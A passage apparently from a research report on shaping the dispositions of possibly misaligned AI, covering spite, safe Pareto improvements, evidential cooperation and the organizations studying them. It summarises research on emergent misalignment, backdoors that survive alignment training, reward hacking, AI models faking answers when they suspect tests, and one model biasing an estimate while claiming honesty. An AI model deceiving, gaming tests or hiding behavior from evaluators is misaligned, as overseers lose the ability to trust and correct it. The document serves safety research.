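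For Eli, a factor of five would remove the benefit of trying to give an AI partly human values. The possible near miss would count for 5 points against it instead of 1, which equals the gain he expects. For someone who rates an s-risk outcome at −100, halving a misaligned AI's 1% chance of causing one was worth 0.005 points in the first section. Multiplying this by five gives 0.025 points, still a small fraction of the value of cutting the probability of misalignment by one percentage point. The factor could therefore settle Eli's choice between two dispositions without making shaping more important to him than alignment.

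Researchers who disagree about these designs could spend their time lobbying for their own side's version. Finnveden describes a similar struggle between two factions that can either compete for influence or work on something both value. Suppose a year of lobbying gives a researcher's side 5 points and takes 5 from the other side, while a year of work against spite gives each side 3. Lobbying looks better if she considers only her own year. But on distant planets, researchers on both sides face the same choice. Let *a* be her influence on those who share her values and *b* her influence on an equal number who hold the opposing view. Lobbying is then worth 5*a* − 5*b* to her and work against spite 3*a* + 3*b*, so she should work against spite if *b/a* is above one quarter. She would therefore choose the shared work under Finnveden's guess of one third for distant civilizations, but lobbying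 under his minimum of 10% for people with opposing priorities.

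## Whether trained dispositions would last in a misaligned AI

Both reasons for shaping an AI depend on the developers' influence lasting even if alignment fails. In the running example, a disposition has a 5% chance of lasting if alignment fails. If that chance were zero, Dana's 0.5 points and Eli's 0.125 would also be zero. But an AI is misaligned because its developers tried and failed to give it certain values, so it seems odd to expect the same developers to remove its spite with the same methods.

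### Why some traits may be easier to influence

Finnveden argues, in his list of projects for Forethought, that some properties take more search to find than others. Training adjusts a model in many small steps until its behavior scores well, so it is in effect a search through a vast number of possible models. Only a highly targeted search would find something as complex as human values. But an absence of spite might be common among the models that certain kinds of training produce, even without being targeted. Developers would then only have to choose one of those kinds of training.

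Suppose that 30% of training runs produce an AI without spite and 0.1% produce a corrigible one. Five independent runs would have an 83% chance of producing at least one AI without spite, but only a 0.5% chance of producing a corrigible one. Finnveden mentions a last resort in which developers train several models under different conditions, test them all and deploy the best. He expects this could easily fail, because the models might know what the tests were for and fake their answers. He also thinks corrigibility could be common under some kinds of training, in which case the same research would help with alignment.

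Clifton and colleagues argue that coarse changes to training may be enough. Ranking AIs against one another favors spite, and developers can foresee this without knowing what else the AIs will want. Two AIs that report to human overseers might come to care about the truth, human approval, or something that went along with approval during training. Whichever it is, dropping the ranking removes the pressure toward spite. Similarly, someone watching human evolution could have guessed that people would sometimes want to help or hurt one another, without knowing what else they would want.

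At some point an AI may understand that it is in training and behave well only to get through it. It then earns the same reward whatever it wants, so rewards can favor harmless goals over spiteful ones only before then. Clifton and colleagues also expect coarse changes to an AI's preferences to work better than fine adjustments to how it bargains, such as caution about commitments. If they are right, an absence of spite is more likely to last than a readiness to accept safe Pareto improvements (SPIs).

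### How the change could be lost

Developers often change a model's behavior by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on a smaller set of examples. Finnveden doubts that the effects would extend to a misaligned AI's most important decisions, because the AI would make those after humans had lost control, and developers can train it only on situations they can set up. Fine-tuning may also change behavior only in the kinds of cases developers can test. He is somewhat more confident that traits would last if they appeared after a large change, such as a change to the data for pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns from text.

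Later training could also erase a trait. Developers now extend a model's abilities through very large-scale reinforcement learning, and its character can drift in the process. Deception, though it defeats alignment, could preserve a trait, because an AI that behaves well only to get through training keeps whatever values it already has. This helps only if the AI acquired the harmless disposition before it became deceptive and had not yet acquired spite.

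Even if a lack of spite survives training, the AI might reject it on reflection. It would have no obvious reason to start valuing others' suffering for its own sake, but it may notice that spiteful agents sometimes get better terms in bargaining. An AI that had only learned to talk as though it disliked cruelty would have no real dislike of cruelty to give up.

Finally, an AI that builds a more capable successor faces its own alignment problem and might fail to solve it, as humans did. The AI has to pass a disposition on to its successor unless the disposition has its effect early, as caution about irreversible commitments can.

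The table below splits the chance that a disposition lasts into these four steps, using invented numbers. The middle column gives the 5% used in the running example. The last two rows show what work on spite is worth to Dana and Eli, given the resulting chance.

| Step | Hopeful | Middle | Doubtful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training produces the disposition although alignment fails | 80% | 50% | 20% |
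| It survives later training | 80% | 40% | 20% |
| It survives the AI's reflection | 80% | 50% | 50% |
| It passes to successors | 80% | 50% | 25% |
| Chance that it lasts | 41% | 5% | 0.5% |
| Value to Dana | 4.1 points | 0.5 points | 0.05 points |
| Value to Eli | 1.0 points | 0.125 points | 0.01 points |

The same effort on alignment was worth 0.4 points to Dana and 0.2 to Eli, so she should choose the work on spite if the chance is above 4%, and he should if it is above 8%. Experiments on language models provide some evidence about the first two steps and very little about the others.

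### Narrow training can change a model's whole character

In 2025 Jan Betley and other researchers described emergent misalignment. When they fine-tuned language models on a narrow kind of bad behavior, such as writing insecure code, the models behaved worse in general. For example, the models were more likely to promote anti-human views in conversations that had nothing to do with code.

Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, reproduced the effect in OpenAI's GPT-4.1 with one dataset of insecure code and another of reward hacking, which means exploiting flaws in how a task is scored. They also made a harmless dataset in which the assistant, when asked about music, art or books, expresses unpopular tastes, such as a liking for solos on an out-of-tune recorder. Training on these answers also made GPT-4.1 somewhat misaligned, while training on popular tastes did not.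 Tan and colleagues suggest that the model detects malign intent in the examples and shifts its general character to match.

The Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) calls such a bundle of correlated traits a persona, and studies how spitefulness, sadism and punitiveness arise in language models. Emergent misalignment somewhat supports the argument from coarse changes, since a small change in data shifted many traits that nobody had specified. It also suggests that later training could easily undo such a change, if even a taste in music can shift a model's character. These experiments are most relevant to suffering risks, because malice is one of the traits that spread. They matter for evidential cooperation in large worlds (ECL) to the extent that a malicious AI would also treat distant civilizations badly.

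The effect of alignment pre-training is often modest. In *Inoculation Prompting Composes With Alignment Pretraining*, three models with 6.9 billion parameters showed emergent misalignment at rates between 6.6% and 7.3%. Two of them had undergone pre-training designed to make them better aligned. These two did not resist misalignment better than the third, though one might have expected them to if changes to pre-training have deeper effects than fine-tuning, as Finnveden suggests. But models this small may be a poor guide to large ones.

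A model that learns bad behavior in training does not always become misaligned more broadly. *Models may behave differently in graded episodes* examines a model that learned to hack rewards and reports no case in which it took on a misaligned persona. The model also showed no misaligned behavior on questions that earlier work had used to detect such behavior.

### Keeping an unwanted trait from spreading

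Inoculation prompting is a way to train a model on flawed data without the model picking up the flaw as a general trait. Developers add an instruction asking for the unwanted behavior to the training examples, and remove the instruction when they use the model. Tan and colleagues wrote the paper on it with CLR researchers, and a project in Anthropic's fellowship program developed the method at about the same time.

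Tan and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on answers to math questions that were all in Spanish and in capital letters. Normally the model learns both habits. When every example came with an instruction to speak Spanish, the model afterwards answered in English, though still often in capitals. In another test, half the answers were in Spanish and half in French. Without any instruction in training, the model later replied in Spanish about 60% of the time, but when only the Spanish half came with an instruction, it reliably replied in French.

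The same method worked against emergent misalignment. An instruction describing the assistant as malicious and evil greatly reduced misaligned answers with all three datasets, while the model still learned the narrow behavior in each. Tan and colleagues obtained similar results with GPT-4.1-mini and Alibaba's Qwen2.5-32B. In the three models with 6.9 billion parameters, inoculation cut the misalignment rate to 0.2–0.3%.

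According to Tan and colleagues, the instruction makes the bad examples less surprising, which reduces the pressure from training to change the model's general character. One piece of evidence is that a similarly worded control instruction that didn't mention the flaw in the code had no effect. In another experiment, an instruction that relied on a made-up association worked only after the model had learned that association.

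If the method also worked for spite, developers could keep some competitive training for the skills it teaches, while telling the model that it is playing a ruthless competitor. Dana would value this most, since it could remove a source of spite without the loss of capability that developers would resist.

However, inoculation may only hide the behavior. Tan and colleagues found that some instructions still brought out broad misalignment in inoculated models, including one that said only that the model writes insecure code and did not ask for malice. This matters for suffering risks because a war between AIs would be unlike almost anything in training. In such a war, spite that appears only in rare situations could do nearly as much harm as constant spite.

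Riché and Warncke give another reason for caution in *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results*. A model can learn to show a trained trait only in response to the prompts used in training. Some of inoculation's apparent success then comes from removing those prompts, which can weaken wanted traits along with unwanted ones. They found signs of this across seven experimental setups but could not say how much of the effect it explains. Rewording the instructions sometimes restored the wanted traits, but often restored the unwanted ones too.

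*Inoculation Adapters Improve Upon Inoculation Prompting* describes a newer method that replaces the instruction with a small set of extra weights that already carries the unwanted trait. Developers attach these weights, train the model on the flawed data, and then discard them. This also works for traits that no instruction reliably brings out. Across nine setups and five model families, the method balanced keeping wanted traits and suppressing unwanted ones better than four other methods did, though the size of the improvement is very uncertain. Versions that kept more of the wanted trait generally suppressed the unwanted one less.

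Suppressing a trait is also easier than teaching its opposite. *Why Inoculation Prompting Fails on Sycophancy* tests whether inoculation stops models from agreeing with users' false claims. To pass, a model had to reject the claim and give the right answer, which inoculated models rarely did. Preventing spite requires only suppression, but recognizing another agent's surrogate goal is a skill that an AI has to learn.

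### Choosing how training fails

Some researchers want to influence which motives a model tries out during reinforcement learning. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Summer Update 2026* (2026) lists a piece on this among its publications from the first half of the year. Rewards depend on what a model does, and very different motives can lead to the same action. In a negotiation game, a model might earn the same reward for the same deal whether it used honest collaboration, flattery or subtle coercion, but the habits it strengthens may lead to different behavior elsewhere.

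The researchers think developers could therefore steer a model toward better motives without lowering its rewards. The model would have less reason to look for a way around this training than around a block on a high-reward action. This could help even if a company trained its AI to compete ruthlessly, since the AI might become good at competing without becoming cruel. But a model that understood its training could steer it by earning high rewards in ways that strengthen the motives it already has. The case is mostly theoretical so far, and existing experiments do not separate the effect of a model's motives from the effect of its actions.

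Redwood Research's *Fail safe(r) at alignment by channeling reward-hacking into a "spillway" motivation* proposes a method with a similar aim, for the case where a model learns to hack rewards despite its developers' efforts. The developers would give the model a fairly harmless motive in advance, a wish to score well that they can easily satisfy, so that reward hacking strengthens this motive instead of a desire for power.

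*Early-stage empirical work on “spillway motivations”* reports a first test in which experimenters trained a model on documents about an invented persona with the spillway motive, then on examples in which the assistant was that persona. The model hacked rewards about 10% of the time when tested, compared with about 50% with the best general inoculation prompt and about 100% with the documents alone.

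Spillway design is a form of shaping, but the test measured only how often the model exploited the scoring. Dana would want to know whether the same preparation makes an AI less willing to threaten others, and Eli would want to know how it affects the way the AI treats strangers with different values.

### Values that appear in unrelated tasks

A trained disposition is of little use if it doesn't generalize beyond its training examples. Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026) show in *Value Leakage* that models' values can affect seemingly unrelated tasks. They asked models for the most accurate possible estimate of quantities such as the number of spots on all living giraffes. The user mentioned a bet with a friend. In one version, the user would donate to a good cause if the estimate was above a threshold and to a bad cause otherwise. In the other, the causes were swapped.

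The threshold was the median of the model's own answers without the bet, so a model that ignored the bet would land on the good side half the time. The researchers measured bias as

*bias = 2 × (share of answers on the good side − 0.5)*

which is 0 for a model that ignores the bet and 1 for one that always triggers the good donation. Across nine such questions, Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro had a bias of about 0.8, so about 90% of their answers fell on the good side. GPT-5.6 had a bias of 0.16, which means 58%.

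In one example, Claude Opus 4.6 started from an estimate of 54 million spots and kept lowering it until it reached 36 million, just below the 40 million threshold. It repeatedly wrote in its reasoning that the estimate was honest. Qwen and Gemini models more often wrote that they were aiming for the good donation.

A general preference for good outcomes affects the answers to a question about giraffes, even when the user asks for accuracy. This is mildly encouraging for someone who hopes to shape an AI, and equally so for both reasons. It is less encouraging that developers can easily miss the bias, because it appears only when one compares many answers to paired questions. Betley and colleagues think it may also be hard to train away, because no single answer contains anything to penalize.

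In one of their experiments, coding agents graded texts that all came from the same model but were labeled with the names of different models. Claude Code gave higher grades to texts labeled as an older Claude model's work than to those labeled as the work of OpenAI's GPT-4o. OpenAI's agent Codex did the reverse on one of two datasets. An AI that favored its own maker in a dispute might find it harder to reach a settlement with another company's AI, but a small bias in grading is very different from a willingness to fight.

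The experiments cannot rank models by how well they keep their values out of their answers, because the researchers developed most of the tests on Claude models and a low score may mean only that a model has weak preferences about donations. There is other evidence, though, that models differ in what they value. *Stress-testing model specs reveals character differences among language models* (Zhang, Sleight and colleagues, 2025) used more than 300,000 generated requests in which two principles conflict, and found distinct priorities in models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI. Developers' choices probably explain part of these differences, but the comparison cannot show which choices matter or whether the differences would survive much more training.

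### Measuring dispositions that matter in a conflict

Taylor's *Measurement Research Agenda* describes how CLR planned to study traits that make an AI more likely to contribute to an s-risk. These include preferences, such as spite, vengefulness and a liking for risk, and habits, such as making large threats, escalating disputes or recommending excessive punishments. They also include the lack of useful abilities, such as finding an agreement that benefits everyone. Taylor proposes measuring these traits in current models and then finding out which kinds of training, instructions or data strengthen or weaken them.

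Riché counts something as a preference only if it guides a model's choices in a wide range of situations, including some unlike its training. When she wrote, she was fine-tuning models to act spitefully in simple games based on the prisoner's dilemma and testing whether they were spiteful elsewhere. Another version of the experiment trained models to help a spiteful user and tested whether they stayed spiteful without one. If spite spreads easily from such narrow cases, developers have more reason to keep it out of the training data.

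The measurements are meant to predict what a powerful AI would do in a high-stakes conflict, which nobody can yet simulate realistically. Taylor would instead check whether a measurement predicts behavior across the situations that researchers can set up, whether different methods agree, and whether rewording a question changes the result. She is fairly uncertain whether any of this will carry over to far more advanced systems, and she expects more from the skills researchers would gain than from the measurements themselves. The Center on Long-Term Risk has since moved its empirical work to personas, and it said in July 2026 that it was narrowing this work to malevolent ones.

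DiGiovanni leads a separate effort to test whether models reason badly about SPIs. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) agenda, some tests check whether models recommend irreversible commitments without considering safer alternatives, or fail to suggest an SPI where one is clearly advisable. Others check whether a model understands the concept when it is explained, and whether it treats disputed questions as settled. CLR wants to start with ordinary chats and move on to negotiations in which AI agents delegate to other agents.

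DiGiovanni's guide, *Evals for SPI-incompatible behavior and reasoning*, explains his recommended workflow and what he counts as an unambiguous failure. By July 2026, CLR had also posted a brief report on its first tests of whether models make commitments that unwisely rule out SPIs, but a staff shortage was holding back further progress.

CLR expects that clear failures may appear in only a small fraction of high-stakes prompts. If a model fails on 1% of them, a test with 100 independent prompts would miss the problem 37% of the time, and one with 300 would miss it 5% of the time. The work is mainly relevant to suffering risks because it is about what happens when bargaining breaks down. It also involves competence more than values, so a misaligned AI might keep what it learned because the knowledge was useful to it.

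### Leanings in decision theory

An AI can practice ECL only with a suitable decision theory, so the leanings of language models matter mostly to Eli.

In 2024, Oesterheld and others published a dataset of questions about Newcomb-like problems, in which an agent's choice is evidence about something it does not cause. Anna's game against her near-copy is an example. Some questions, such as what evidential decision theory (EDT) recommends in a given case, have undisputed answers. Others ask what the agent ought to do, which decision theorists disagree about. The models tested differed considerably in their attitudes, and those that did better on the undisputed questions tended to favor EDT more.

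If this pattern held for far more capable AIs, many of them would favor EDT anyway, and efforts to make them favor it would add little. But the models of 2024 are weak evidence for this. The pattern might come from their training data, and a model that endorses EDT in a quiz may not follow it when something is at stake.

Training could also change these leanings by accident. Suppose two copies of a model play Anna's game, and training strengthens whichever choice earns a copy more money on average. If each copy independently chooses at random, cooperating half the time, cooperation earns $1.50 on average and defection $3, so the model learns to defect. If both copies always make the same choice, cooperation earns $3 and defection $1, so it learns to cooperate. Although the rules and payoffs are the same in both cases, a technical detail that developers chose for other reasons might determine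 which choice the model learns. Forethought points to theoretical work from 2021 on which kinds of training lead to which kinds of decisions.

These leanings may survive reflection better than other dispositions would. CLR's agenda on SPIs says that attitudes to decision theory are not self-correcting, so later AIs' views could depend on what earlier AIs and humans happened to believe. Eli could take this as a reason to act early, but the same dependence would also make a mistake hard to undo.

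### Steering behavior that developers cannot see

None of the experiments so far reproduces the puzzle, in which developers have failed to remove a bad disposition and try to soften it anyway. Researchers can imitate this situation with a backdoor, a behavior that a model shows only when a prompt contains a certain trigger. The trigger represents the moment when a misaligned AI stops pretending to be aligned. Taylor cites 2024 work by Evan Hubinger and others in which alignment training did not always remove a backdoor if the training prompts lacked the trigger. This is evidence that a disposition can survive later training, though the disposition in that work was a bad one.

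Tan and colleagues tried to prevent a backdoor from forming. They fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 6,000 examples of insecure code with a trigger in the prompt and 6,000 examples of secure code without it, which made the model misaligned only when the trigger appeared. Adding an instruction to be evil only in response to an unusual token greatly weakened the backdoor, even though the instruction did not name the trigger. An instruction that did not mention a trigger was much less effective. Developers who used this method would have to suspect in advance that their data contained a backdoor.

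Stastny designed an experiment that comes closer to shaping. A model learns to reply to the trigger with a hateful sentence, sometimes in capitals and sometimes in lowercase. The experimenter then trains it, on prompts without the trigger, to write everything in lowercase, and checks whether the trigger still produces the hateful sentence but only in lowercase. The hatred represents misalignment that developers cannot remove, and the capitals represent a trait, such as spite, that they might still be able to remove. A consistently lowercase hateful reply would show that training can improve one part of a hidden behavior while leaving the rest in place.

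A model with such a backdoor does not try to protect it, but a far more capable AI might understand what its developers were doing and behave differently whenever it suspected a test. Current models show a faint sign of this. When Betley and colleagues added a note to the giraffe question and similar prompts saying that each was an evaluation, the models' values influenced their answers less on average. An AI that could reliably tell tests from real conflicts might show no spite in any test but still act spitefully in a war.

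## Which organizations and researchers hold each view

Most research on shaping a misaligned AI comes from a few small organizations, and many of the researchers have worked together. Those who want to reduce suffering overlap with those who want to cooperate with distant civilizations. The Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR), which works to reduce suffering risks, also published the paper that introduced evidential cooperation in large worlds (ECL). Two of the people who developed ECL still advise CLR or help to govern it.

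### How CLR came to study both

The Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) began as a student group in Switzerland and for several years called itself the Foundational Research Institute. It dates its founding to July 2013. According to its *Transparency* page, updated in October 2026, volunteers did all the work in 2013, and expenses in 2014 were $28,422. Brian Tomasik, who writes essays on reducing suffering, did much of the early thinking. In the history that accompanies its *2023 Fundraiser*, CLR says it coined the term "risks of astronomical suffering" in 2016, the same year Gloor's report on suffering-focused AI safety appeared.

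Oesterheld worked there from 2016 to 2018 and published his paper on ECL in August 2017. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Overview* of ECL, from November 2017, credits Gloor with the first part of *Commenting on MSR*, an introduction to the idea, so Gloor wrote early texts on both reasons for shaping AI. The researchers were also developing surrogate goals in these years.

In 2019, CLR dropped its many projects other than research on s-risks. It belonged to the Effective Altruism Foundation, a Swiss charity, until the end of 2021, and then became an independent charity in London. CLR summarizes its legal purposes as advancing education about emerging technologies such as AI and pursuing other charitable aims that its trustees choose, especially grantmaking. The summary does not mention suffering, which CLR mentions only when describing its own goals.

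### What CLR works on now

The Center on Long-Term Risk says on its homepage that its goal is to address worst-case risks from the development and deployment of advanced AI. In its *Annual Review & Fundraiser 2025*, managing director Tristan Cook writes that the center aims to reduce s-risks, mainly by reducing conflict and promoting cooperation between powerful AI systems.

Someone can support this goal without holding a suffering-focused view. In its fundraiser for 2023, CLR told donors that they might also support it because they doubted the future would be good enough to make preventing extinction the priority, or because so few people work on s-risks. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former lead researcher, wrote in the same fundraiser that people with almost any ethical outlook should treat both s-risks and cooperation between AIs as urgent.

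The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Team* page lists nine staff: three in management, community work and operations, two who do conceptual research and four who run experiments. The center also has four independent research affiliates and eight summer fellows. Jesse Clifton stepped down as executive director in January 2025, and Cook and Mia Taylor took over. Taylor left that August.

The Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) now has two research agendas, one on how language models acquire undesirable personas and the other on safe Pareto improvements (SPIs). In July 2026, CLR reported that six of its eight fellows were working on personas, one on SPIs and one on broader strategy for reducing suffering risks.

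DiGiovanni leads the work on SPIs. In February 2026, CLR held a workshop on what AI companies could do to make their systems more likely to use SPIs. Outside participants urged CLR to clarify the underlying concepts and test models for unambiguously bad behavior, and CLR included these suggestions in the agenda it published in April. CLR is also building a benchmark of how well AI models understand SPIs, because it hopes AI can take over some of the research. To find more people for this work, it planned a four-week online course for August, at about five to seven hours a week.

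CLR also studies when its own proposals could make s-risks worse, and which developments would show that it is safe to act on them. It has kept much of this research private, so outsiders can see which projects CLR chose but only some of its reasons for expecting them to help.

CLR studies malicious personas because it considers them an especially worrying alignment failure for s-risks. Other organizations have taken up this research without adopting CLR's reason for it. According to the 2025 review, OpenAI, Anthropic and many others followed up on the work on emergent misalignment, and Anthropic found inoculation prompting useful against reward hacking. These projects would be worth doing even if astronomical suffering were very unlikely, because a malicious model is also dangerous in ordinary use.

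CLR gets its money from individual donors and from institutions including Macroscopic Ventures, the Survival and Flourishing Fund, Community Foundation Ireland and Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy). A funding shortfall forced CLR to cut its original 2023 budget by 30%, and staff took voluntary pay cuts. It then sought $2.17 million to build twelve months of reserves, with a minimum of $750,000. For 2026 it sought $400,000. These requests do not show how much CLR shrank, because each depended on how much money it already had.

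### How ECL lost its place among CLR's priorities

In its fundraiser for 2023, CLR offered ECL as a reason to donate. It argued that if people should consider what their choices imply about distant agents, those implications could matter far more than anything the choices cause. It described itself as one of the few organizations working on the subject. Emery Cooper, then a researcher there, had spent most of the previous year on what ECL implies for people's priorities. Her work covered the design of AI and how to construct the compromise goal that cooperating agents would pursue. Before he left for OpenAI, Kokotajlo had built a model of ECL and identified the questions that determine its practical importance.

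CLR saw this work as compatible with its existing work on conflict, because ECL gave it another reason to work on conflict. If agents across the universe should serve a compromise between their values, it becomes much more important that even aligned AIs cooperate well with agents who want different things.

The Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) still lists papers by Oesterheld and Treutlein and a series of posts by Finnveden in its current *Overview* of ECL, but states there that ECL is "not currently one of our research priorities". This does not show that CLR has concluded ECL is wrong.

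CLR's researchers differ on the question. DiGiovanni, who argues that ECL might not be able to guide action, leads one of its two agendas. James Faville, an affiliate, works on acausal interactions and conflict between AIs. In 2025 CLR also published summaries for outside researchers of its earlier internal work on an "overseer's manual" for preventing serious mistakes in acausal trade, in which agents who cannot communicate bargain by reasoning about one another. Someone who doubts ECL can still think this work is important, because threats from distant agents could do harm even if cooperating with them gained nothing.

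### Oesterheld, Nguyen and Cooper's project

Oesterheld, Chi Nguyen and Cooper, who all have close ties to CLR, later sought money for their own work on acausal interactions. Oesterheld still advises CLR. Nguyen once managed its summer fellowship and is now one of its six trustees. She had researched ECL in 2023 with informal guidance from Oesterheld. Cooper was a summer fellow at CLR before she joined its staff. They described their plans in *Acausal safety*, a page on Manifund, a website where donors fund charitable projects. The money was mainly for Cooper's salary, and Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, was to host the part of the project that needed funding.

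Like Finnveden, they wanted even a misaligned AI to treat distant civilizations well, but they expected the project to also help if alignment succeeds. If an aligned AI reasons badly about decisions, other agents might exploit it until it has lost all of humanity's resources, while better reasoning might multiply the value of what humanity achieves.

They mainly wanted to keep AI systems from adopting causal decision theory (CDT) by accident. They feared that early AI systems could pass a preference for CDT on to people, since most people know little about decision theory and can ask a language model about it more easily than an expert. Those people might then build CDT into later systems. In one proposed experiment, researchers would train language models on the prisoner's dilemma against copies of themselves, in a way that should teach them to act as CDT recommends. They would then check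 whether the models' stated opinions about decision theory had also changed.

The team also thought that AI should sometimes consider what happens if all its copies give the same advice. Suppose a thousand visitors to a city ask the same model for a quiet beach. If every copy recommends the same one, it won't be quiet. A model that takes its other copies into account could spread the visitors across several beaches, which would be useful whether or not distant civilizations exist.

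The researchers' team had formed around acausal interactions, but they listed SPIs, CLR's main conceptual project, among the projects they might take up later. They thought SPIs could greatly improve the worst outcomes of conflict between AIs. They also listed making a misaligned AI's values more open to trade with other agents.

The project received five donations totaling $80,050, including two of $30,000. Thomas Larsen, who distributed some of Manifund's money, called the project very promising and trusted the team, but he thought it somewhat likely that they would make no progress and warned that progress might do harm. Larsen added that Good Ventures, the main foundation behind Open Philanthropy's grants, did not fund this type of work. Open Philanthropy could still recommend it to other donors, but much less money was available from them.

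In a progress update, Nguyen reported that the team had shifted to measuring and improving how well language models reason about questions whose answers nobody can check, such as those in philosophy. They had built a dataset and were developing a model to criticize arguments. They hoped it could soon help with acausal research and expected it to help other AI safety work too. They had also drafted 10 to 15 posts to explain the field. They had not yet drawn on the donations but later withdrew the full amount.

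According to *Caspar Oesterheld*, a profile by the AI safety training program MATS, Oesterheld now works on this kind of reasoning at Redwood Research, much of it with Anthropic. This work does not depend on the arguments for ECL, so its success would not be evidence for ECL, and Anthropic's interest in it does not mean that Anthropic accepts ECL.

Treutlein made a similar move after publishing his model of ECL in 2023. He worked at Truthful AI, where he and Jan Betley led the research on how models' values affect their answers to unrelated questions. Niels Warncke, who leads CLR's experiments, contributed to that research.

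### The Center for Reducing Suffering

The Center for Reducing Suffering (CRS) focuses on suffering, but the governance program it set out in 2026 uses different means from CLR's. In *The Case for Suffering-Focused AI Governance*, CRS warns that AI could increase suffering, perhaps on an astronomical scale, by intensifying conflict, concentrating power or enabling new kinds of misuse. It proposes a field of research on how institutions, policies and norms could prevent this.

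Researchers in this field would examine policies that governments are already considering for other reasons, such as national security or the danger of biological weapons, to see whether they also reduce suffering, and might then suggest changes. For example, a law on dangerous AI might protect people from attack but ignore animals and any AI systems that can suffer. CRS would choose between problems by how much suffering is at stake, how easily people could make progress and how little attention each receives.

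CRS lists better monitoring of AI systems, limits on their use and international cooperation as examples of useful measures. These mainly affect what people do with AI, whereas shaping affects what an AI would do if people lost control. The two could still help each other. For example, a rule requiring companies to test for spite would give them a reason to train it out.

CRS expects its proposal to appeal most to people who already prioritize reducing suffering. It also addresses those who are unsure, since almost every plausible moral theory treats suffering as very important. Its argument does not depend on ECL or any particular decision theory.

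The Center for Reducing Suffering (CRS) also runs an introductory fellowship on s-risks, and Tomasik advises both CRS and CLR. Both organizations are concerned with s-risks, but CRS's governance program also covers public health, animal welfare and democracy, which are not part of CLR's two agendas.

### Forethought and Finnveden

Forethought, which published Finnveden's list of projects, is a non-profit that studies how people can manage the transition to a world with superintelligent AI. Its mission is not specifically about suffering or ECL. According to its *2025 Fundraiser* (2025), its likely topics for 2026 included the character of AI systems, the use of AI to stage a coup, space governance and ways to reach a very good future.

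Two of these plans relate to shaping AI. Research on AI character covers what developers should write in a model spec, and Forethought has already advised companies on this. Its researchers also planned to study when people could make deals with misaligned AIs. Such deals would help prevent conflict, but Forethought's stated purpose for studying them is to lower the risk of an AI takeover.

Forethought is much better funded than the acausal project. It planned to spend $4.1 million in 2026, enough for about 13 full-time positions, or $5.1 million and 16 positions if it could expand. The acausal project's $80,050 is about 2% of the smaller budget, although its team was also applying for money elsewhere. Forethought sought another $3.9 million to fund the larger plan through June 2027. Coefficient Giving and Longview, which advises donors, had both endorsed it.

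Forethought's profile page *Lukas Finnveden* describes him as a research affiliate and dates his list of backup plans for misaligned AI to January 3, 2024. He published his main posts on ECL on his own blog in 2023, while he worked at Open Philanthropy. In *Implications of ECL*, he writes that everything on the blog represents only his views, not his employer's. Open Philanthropy's funding of CLR and its recommendation of Forethought therefore don't show whether it accepts his argument.

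Finnveden is now a research analyst at Redwood Research and again writes that his views are his own. He also recommended CLR in a testimonial for its 2023 fundraiser, writing that its focus areas seemed to him the most important for reducing future suffering and that he had learned a lot from its research. He could say this without ranking suffering above everything else, since ECL can itself favor work to reduce suffering.

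The table below lists each organization's or researcher's stated reasons separately from their current work. Entries for individuals describe their own positions, not their employers'.

| Organization or researcher | Stated reason or position | Current work | Date of source |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLR | Reduce s-risks from advanced AI | Malevolent personas in language models; SPIs | December 2025 and July 2026 |
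| CRS | Reduce the suffering that AI could cause | Suffering-focused AI governance; introductory fellowship on s-risks | 2026; staff page undated |
| Forethought | Manage the transition to superintelligent AI | AI character, AI-enabled coups, deals with AIs, space governance | 2025 |
| Oesterheld, Nguyen and Cooper | Protect aligned AI from acausal exploitation; make misaligned AI better for distant civilizations | Decision theory in language models at first, then reasoning about questions nobody can check | Undated |
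| Finnveden | ECL makes it more important to improve how misaligned AI treats distant civilizations | Research analyst at Redwood Research | 2023; current profile undated |
| Treutlein | Agents with different values could reach a fair compromise through ECL if they had suitable beliefs | How language models' values affect their answers | 2023 and July 2026 |
| DiGiovanni | ECL might not be able to guide action | Leads CLR's work on SPIs | 2025 and July 2026 |
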